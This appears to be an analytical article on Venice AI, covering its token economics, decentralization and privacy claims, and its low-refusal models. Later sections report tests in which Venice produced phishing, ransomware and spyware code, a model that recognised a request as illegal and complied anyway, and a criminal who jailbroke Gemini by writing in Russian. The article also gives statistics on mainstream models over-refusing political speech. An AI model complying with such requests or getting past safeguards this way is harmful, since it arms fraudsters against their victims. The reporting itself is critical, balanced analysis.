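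Someone who stakes VVV gets a daily share of Venice's computing capacity equal to their share of all the VVV that active users have staked. Suppose the capacity is worth $100,000 a day and active users have staked 10 million VVV. A person with 1,000 of those tokens gets $10 of use a day. If other active users stake another 10 million, that person gets $5 a day, unless Venice adds capacity.

This made VVV hard for a business to plan around. A developer whose application needed $10 of computing a day could lose half of it because other people had bought tokens. Voorhees conceded the problem when he explained why Venice had created a second token. AMBCrypto quoted him as saying that VVV's allocation was "too volatile to be useful for serious people needing inference over time."

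### DIEM and its price

Venice launched the second token, DIEM, in August 2025. Each staked DIEM gives its holder $1 of API credit every day, regardless of how many other people stake. The Block's description mentions only $1 of credit that never expires, but Voorhees gives the figure as $1 a day, as do Forster and Koh. The market price also makes sense only if the credit is daily. One DIEM cost $1,362 in August 2026, so a buyer who used the full credit every day would recover the price in about three years and nine months, if Venice kept honoring the token.

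Holders of VVV can also create DIEM by locking up staked VVV. Forster and Koh calculated that creating one DIEM required locking up $6,283 worth of VVV, 4.6 times the price of buying an existing DIEM. While locked, the VVV earns 80% of the normal staking reward. The owner can unlock it later by destroying the DIEM, but it may have lost value by then. Someone who only wants to use AI would do better to buy DIEM.

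Each DIEM provides a fixed dollar amount of computing, but Venice sets the prices, so a DIEM would buy less if Venice raised them. The token also commits Venice to providing computing without a new payment each time. A critic quoted by AMBCrypto argued that DIEM users, unlike subscribers, bring in no new cash, and that Venice might one day have to sell VVV to cover its costs. Voorhees's reply about price stability explains why customers might want DIEM but does not address that concern. He has since told The Block that Venice does not want to sell its VVV, and that neither the company nor its team had sold any.

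### Who gains when VVV rises

Venice also uses part of its revenue to buy and destroy VVV, which reduces the supply and tends to support the price. Forster and Koh put this spending at about $5.4 million a year at July 2026 rates. Venice could stop about 60% of it at any time. Token holders have no vote in the company and no claim on its assets. Many had still thought of VVV as close to a share in Venice, and they objected when the company sold actual shares to investors that July.

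The investors' $65 million bought 8.98% of the company, 1.5 million VVV tokens, and warrants, which are rights to buy another 5 million tokens over eight years for about $66.5 million. The tokens start to unlock after one year and finish unlocking three years later. Critics said Venice had sold the tokens too cheaply. Voorhees replied that the deal could bring in $131 million for 6.5 million tokens, according to The Defiant's *ShapeShift's Voorhees Defends Venice Token Terms After Critics Call Deal Underpriced*. That sum overstates the token price because it includes the $65 million that also paid for the shares.

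Counting the tokens also puts the company's implied value further below the announced $1 billion. At the warrants' price of $13.30 per VVV, the granted tokens are worth about $20 million, which leaves $45 million for the shares and implies the company is worth about $500 million. This is a rough estimate, since locked tokens are worth less than tradable ones, while the warrants have some value too.

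Venice remains the largest holder of VVV, with more than 30 million of the just over 80 million tokens in supply. Each $1 rise in the token's price adds at least $30 million to the paper value of its holding. Voorhees was the company's only investor until 2026, and the new investors took less than a tenth of the shares, so he very likely gains a great deal when VVV rises.

Voorhees's announcements can move the price of VVV. When he revealed that OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, recommended Venice as a model provider, VVV rose 35% in a day, according to yyctrader in *Venice AI Surges Above $600 Million Valuation*. It also rose when the government's order shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Voorhees held his views on privacy long before he had a token to sell, and his financial interest does not make them wrong. But he profits from public alarm about centralized AI, so his claims about Venice's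 safety need to be checked by people who don't profit from that alarm.

### How decentralized Venice is

Venice has described its GPUs as "decentralized compute resources", but one company runs the proxy and the accounts, chooses which models to offer and sets the prices. Spreading prompts across several GPU operators can limit how much each one sees, but it doesn't give users or token holders any control over the service.

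Venice also depends on the companies that train its models. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, no reseller could have kept it running. But Venice can keep its copies of open-weight models, and a dissatisfied user can use the same model through another company. Open-weight access is the most decentralized part of what Venice sells, and it exists because developers such as DeepSeek published their models' parameters.

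The encrypted mode requires users to trust Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and the certificates that authenticate it. Bednar doubts that a chipmaker would forge certificates for a small firm like Venice, since discovery would ruin the chipmaker's reputation. That is a good answer to the fear of a commercial conspiracy, but a weaker one to Voorhees's fear of governments, which might be able to force a chipmaker to cooperate.

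Running an open model at home avoids most of this, but it is expensive. Bednar estimates that a suitable pair of small computers costs about $10,000, or $460 to $480 a month over two years, including electricity. The owner would have to process more than half a billion tokens (fragments of text) a month to save money over a cheap API.

Venice's planned data center would make the service more centralized, because Venice would run the accounts, the proxy and the GPUs. Fewer outside companies would handle users' text, but anyone using private mode there would depend on one company's promise not to keep what they type.

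## Models that rarely refuse, and the evidence of misuse

Along with privacy, Venice sells models that answer requests ChatGPT or Claude would decline. At the launch, Voorhees said, "We're not trying to solve any individual user's morality," according to Dataconomy. He later told Chris that Venice tests models for censorship before offering them and leaves some out.

### The case against refusals

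Voorhees thinks safety filters reflect their makers' politics. The notes to his Unchained interview call an image generator that would not draw white people "absurdly politically correct". He also calls refusals paternalistic because he thinks they treat adults as if they need supervision.

A supporter's essay, The Advocates' *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind*, compares mainstream AI systems to "moral hall monitors" and objects that they redirect users as well as refuse their requests. The complaint about redirection is more serious, because users may not notice that an answer has been softened.

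Critics sometimes call the attitude behind such filters "safetyism". The American free-speech group FIRE uses the term "Preemptive Safetyism" for treating some speech as inherently harmful and blocking it before anyone creates it. FIRE would rather have laws against using AI for fraud or harassment than bans on AI discussing controversial politics.

Refusals block some legitimate speech. Mchangama and White reported in their Time essay that leading AI systems treated Lenny Bruce's routines as harmful. American courts convicted Bruce, a comedian, of obscenity in the 1960s, and later comedians admired him.

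The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts, has better evidence. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, the Board asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive rules. The Board sent the requests from an Australian internet address, mostly to servers in the United States, so a repressive government's own laws cannot easily explain the gap.

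A censor can also use the same techniques deliberately. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) describes a position paper by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, who argue that methods for stopping a model from explaining how to make bombs could equally stop it from answering questions about history or politics.

These are good reasons to change what models refuse, but they don't require a model that refuses nothing. A company could let its model write a flyer against a dictator and still have it refuse to write ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Voorhees rejects that compromise because he trusts no central authority to decide what models should refuse.

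### Dolphin and the deployer's rules

Venice built its own low-refusal model with Dolphin, a team that modifies open-weight models. They started from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The result is named Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, though Venice calls it Venice Uncensored. According to Bankless, it was the default text model on Venice by August 2025.

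Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who started Dolphin, explained his method in general terms in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. The article reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had paid for the project's computing. Developers of ordinary assistants train a model to follow instructions and, at the same time, to decline some of them. Hartford trains his models to follow instructions and lets whoever runs the service decide what they should decline. He said the information was already in the base model, so removing the refusals makes existing knowledge easier to reach but adds none.

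Hartford wants the deployer, the business or person running the model, to set its rules, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood can each have an AI that suits them. The developers also give practical reasons in Hugging Face's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, a copy of their description of the model. They complain that the makers of closed models change system prompts and model versions without warning, which breaks customers' software. They also object that these makers apply one set of values to every application and can see every query.

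Hartford's argument differs from Voorhees's position. A deployer could give Dolphin a strict system prompt and have it refuse many requests. In the Venice app, Venice is the deployer, and it has chosen to set few rules. Under Hartford's argument, Venice has the right to make that choice but is also responsible for it.

404 Media's reporter tried two of Hartford's early models. When the reporter asked about suicide, a Dolphin model gave a warning and a hotline number, then described methods when the reporter insisted. When asked why some races have lower IQs, the same model responded that scientific research does not support the claim, while another of Hartford's uncensored models responded that there was "some evidence" for it. Both models were marketed as uncensored, but they gave opposite answers to a political question, so removing refusals had not made them neutral.

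### Published refusal rates

In July 2025, OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* listed a refusal rate of 2.2% for Venice Uncensored, against 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, did not name the test set or say who ran the test. The prompts were almost certainly ones that mainstream models tend to refuse, since few people would pay for an assistant that refused 71% of ordinary requests. The ranking is believable, but the figures do not show how often Claude refuses a typical user.

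A later version, Venice Uncensored 1.2, reportedly refused even less often. Its makers reported no refusals on more than 4,000 commonly refused prompts, according to TAO Daily's *OpenAI’s Worst Nightmare Just Shipped using Bittensor*, a promotional article on a crypto site. If the count is right, the true refusal rate on such prompts is very probably below 0.1%. Dolphin tuned the model and also wrote a benchmark for refusals. The article does not say whether that was the test used, but if it was, the developers were assessing their own model with their own benchmark.

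TAO Daily also reports that developers of earlier uncensored models often edited the parameters directly, which made the models less capable in general. For version 1.2, Venice and Dolphin instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and they say this kept its reasoning intact. The article gives no scores to support that claim, and refusal rates don't measure reasoning, since a model can answer every question wrongly without refusing any.

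### The limits Venice keeps

Venice does restrict some things, though users can switch off part of the filtering. Dataconomy reported that paying customers could turn off a "Safe Venice" mode at launch. Venice's technical documentation page *Gerar imagens (API compatível com OpenAI)* describes a filter that blurs adult images by default, which developers can disable without a paid subscription.

Users can't control some other limits. Jack explains in a Venice help page, *Why are my videos being blocked?*, that the makers of closed video models, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, enforce their own content rules on Venice customers. Venice can also ban people. Its Korean documentation, *이미지 생성 (OpenAI 호환 API)*, includes an error code for banned or deleted accounts. But according to Bankless, in August 2025 anyone could send 25 text prompts a day without an account or an email address,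 so a banned user could have returned through the free service.

Venice also appears to block some requests to at least one image model. An anonymous user complained in *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only* that many requests to that model failed. According to the error message, the model was tuned for adult content and could not generate images that might include children. The user reported that this happened even when the prompt described an adult, and that identical prompts worked on other models. If so, Venice accepts some mistaken refusals to reduce the chance of sexual images of children.

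That is a sensible trade, but it is hard to reconcile with Voorhees's rule that speech with a machine has no victim. A sexual image of a real person has an obvious victim, and the person who makes it can use it for blackmail. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a report by Ciancaglini and Sancho, two researchers at the security company Trend Micro, describes criminals doing this with services that remove the clothes from ordinary photographs, such as DeepNude, Undress AI and bots on Telegram. Synthetic images of child abuse can hurt someone even when the child shown is invented because, according to the report, a flood of them makes it harder for police to find the real children who need rescuing.

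Children can also use Venice themselves. When a tester for AirDroid, which sells parental-control software, tried to sign in through the Google account of a child under 13, Google asked for a parent's permission. The tester then opened a Venice account with an email address and password, without an age check. Voorhees objects to paternalism on behalf of adults, but a service that does not check ages gives children the same freedom.

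### What Certo got Venice to write

In May 2025 the phone-security company Certo published its own tests of Venice. Taylor, in *Unleashed AI*, reported that the company's researchers asked for a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up money or passwords, and for three kinds of malicious software. Venice supplied all of them:

| Request | What came back |
|---|---|
| Phishing email | A fluent imitation of a bank alert, without a link |
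| Program that records keystrokes | Complete code, with advice on hiding it |
| Ransomware | Code and a ransom note, after a warning about ethical use |
| Android spyware | Several files for secretly recording and sending sound |

The tests show that Venice did not refuse, but they are much weaker evidence that it gave a criminal something useful. Taylor called the code functional, but she described no attempt to run it on a test machine or get it past antivirus software. She also wrote that ChatGPT would firmly refuse the spyware request, but did not show a test of this. Certo has a commercial interest in the result, and the article includes an advertisement for its product that detects malicious apps.

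Before the model produced the spyware, its displayed reasoning identified the request as illegal and then referred to instructions to answer even harmful questions. If those instructions came from Venice, the company did more than leave the model unrestricted, which bears on its responsibility for the result. Taylor does not say which model the researchers used, so the result may not apply to Venice Uncensored.

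Certo also found people promoting Venice on hacking forums as private and uncensored. Taylor pointed out that Venice cost $18 a month, while criminals had charged hundreds or thousands of euros for chatbots such as WormGPT. The posts show that some people thought Venice would appeal to hackers. Taylor did not count the posts or connect any of them to a crime.

### A fraud that used Venice and Gemini

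Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a criminal whose exposed working files the company found in May 2026. He was a Russian speaker who had been posing as a patriotic American on Telegram since 2021. He had about 17,000 subscribers, many of them drawn by QAnon, a conspiracy theory that a secret elite controls the government. He called them "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to deceive.

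The attacker used Google's Gemini for most of the work, getting past its safeguards with a jailbreak and by writing in Russian. Gemini then wrote his posts, managed his servers, tested access keys that were probably stolen and suggested likely passwords for his victims' accounts.

In April 2026 he launched a chatbot that used Venice. It played the part of a terminal in a secret financial system that some QAnon followers expect to replace the banks. Users got three free questions a day and earned more by recruiting others. He had asked Gemini how much he could make from one "pump-and-dump" (talking up a token's price and then selling) once the bot had 5,000 active users. But the chatbot was not working properly when Trend Micro examined it, and his token scheme was disrupted before it brought in any meaningful money.

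He did harm people in other ways. He cracked 29 administrator accounts on websites, broke into at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro reports that he used Gemini, stolen data he had bought and a remote-access program he passed off as a wallet app. It does not link these attacks to the Venice chatbot.

The case shows that a fraudster used Venice, but not that Venice caused anyone's loss. It is more embarrassing for Google, whose refusals did not stop him. Trend Micro does not explain why he chose Venice for the chatbot. He may have wanted a model that would stay in character without objecting, or just found Venice convenient.

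### How much harm Venice adds

Voorhees's defenders can fairly say that criminals do not need Venice. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that most "criminal" chatbots at the end of 2025 were jailbroken versions of mainstream models. One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for what it called an uncensored model on its own machines. The researchers concluded that Xanthorox was very probably passing requests to models from large companies such as Google. People could download uncensored models and run them at home, but none was as powerful as the tuned version of Gemini that Xanthorox seemed to be using.

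This is good evidence that shutting Venice would not have stopped organized cybercrime, but weaker evidence about people with less skill or determination. A jailbreak takes some effort, and the company can block it the next day. Venice needs no jailbreak, and its default model was free. The price of Xanthorox also shows that some criminals will pay about seventeen times the price of an $18 Venice subscription for an AI that doesn't refuse, although they were probably paying partly for Gemini's greater ability.

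Nobody has measured how many people give up after a refusal. If most do, easy access to an uncensored model adds more harm than we would expect from the habits of professional criminals. Most of that harm would be small frauds, harassment and fake images, which need little technical ability.

### Abuse detection without logs

Another reply, that the law should punish people who misuse AI and leave the tool alone, only works if someone can identify those people. A centralized company can search its records for signs of abuse, close the accounts involved and give evidence to the police. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe malicious programs that ask a commercial model to write new code while they run. Once the AI company notices, it can cancel the program's access key, a "kill switch" that the researchers thought would keep such programs from becoming common. They also discuss Anthropic's disclosure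 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign.

Venice can cancel a key too, but first it has to learn of the abuse. Because it doesn't store prompts, it cannot search a customer's past requests for a pattern, such as hundreds of phishing emails to different banks. It would have to rely on victims' complaints or on account and payment records, which do not show what the customer asked for.

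The lack of logs also makes misuse of Venice hard to count. Trend Micro learned of the chatbot because the fraudster left his own files exposed. Google and Anthropic can examine their records and publish what they find, so more cases involving their models will become public even if misuse of Venice is just as common. The small number of known Venice cases is therefore poor evidence that misuse is rare. ShapeShift's dispute over money laundering had the same difficulty.

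Privacy does not require a model that rarely refuses, though. In its ordinary private mode, Venice could check each prompt as it arrived and block the worst requests without breaking its promise not to store prompts. In the encrypted mode, the check would have to run inside the sealed area of the processor or on the user's device, where the user might remove it. These checks would miss abuse that becomes visible only over many requests, but they would stop some of what Certo received. Voorhees's objection to filtering would still apply.

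### More capable models

How much a missing refusal matters depends on what the model can do. Venice Uncensored is a small model, and TAO Daily, which was promoting it, conceded that version 1.2 did not threaten OpenAI's GPT-5. Clumsy ransomware from such a model may save a beginner a few hours of searching. A model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would be far more dangerous without refusals, and nobody could recall it once its parameters were public.

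Misuse could do the most harm in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports Voorhees's side to some extent, because it suggests that beginners lack the practical skill to do the work even with a chatbot that doesn't refuse. But a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. It also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a newer model would help someone with laboratory experience.
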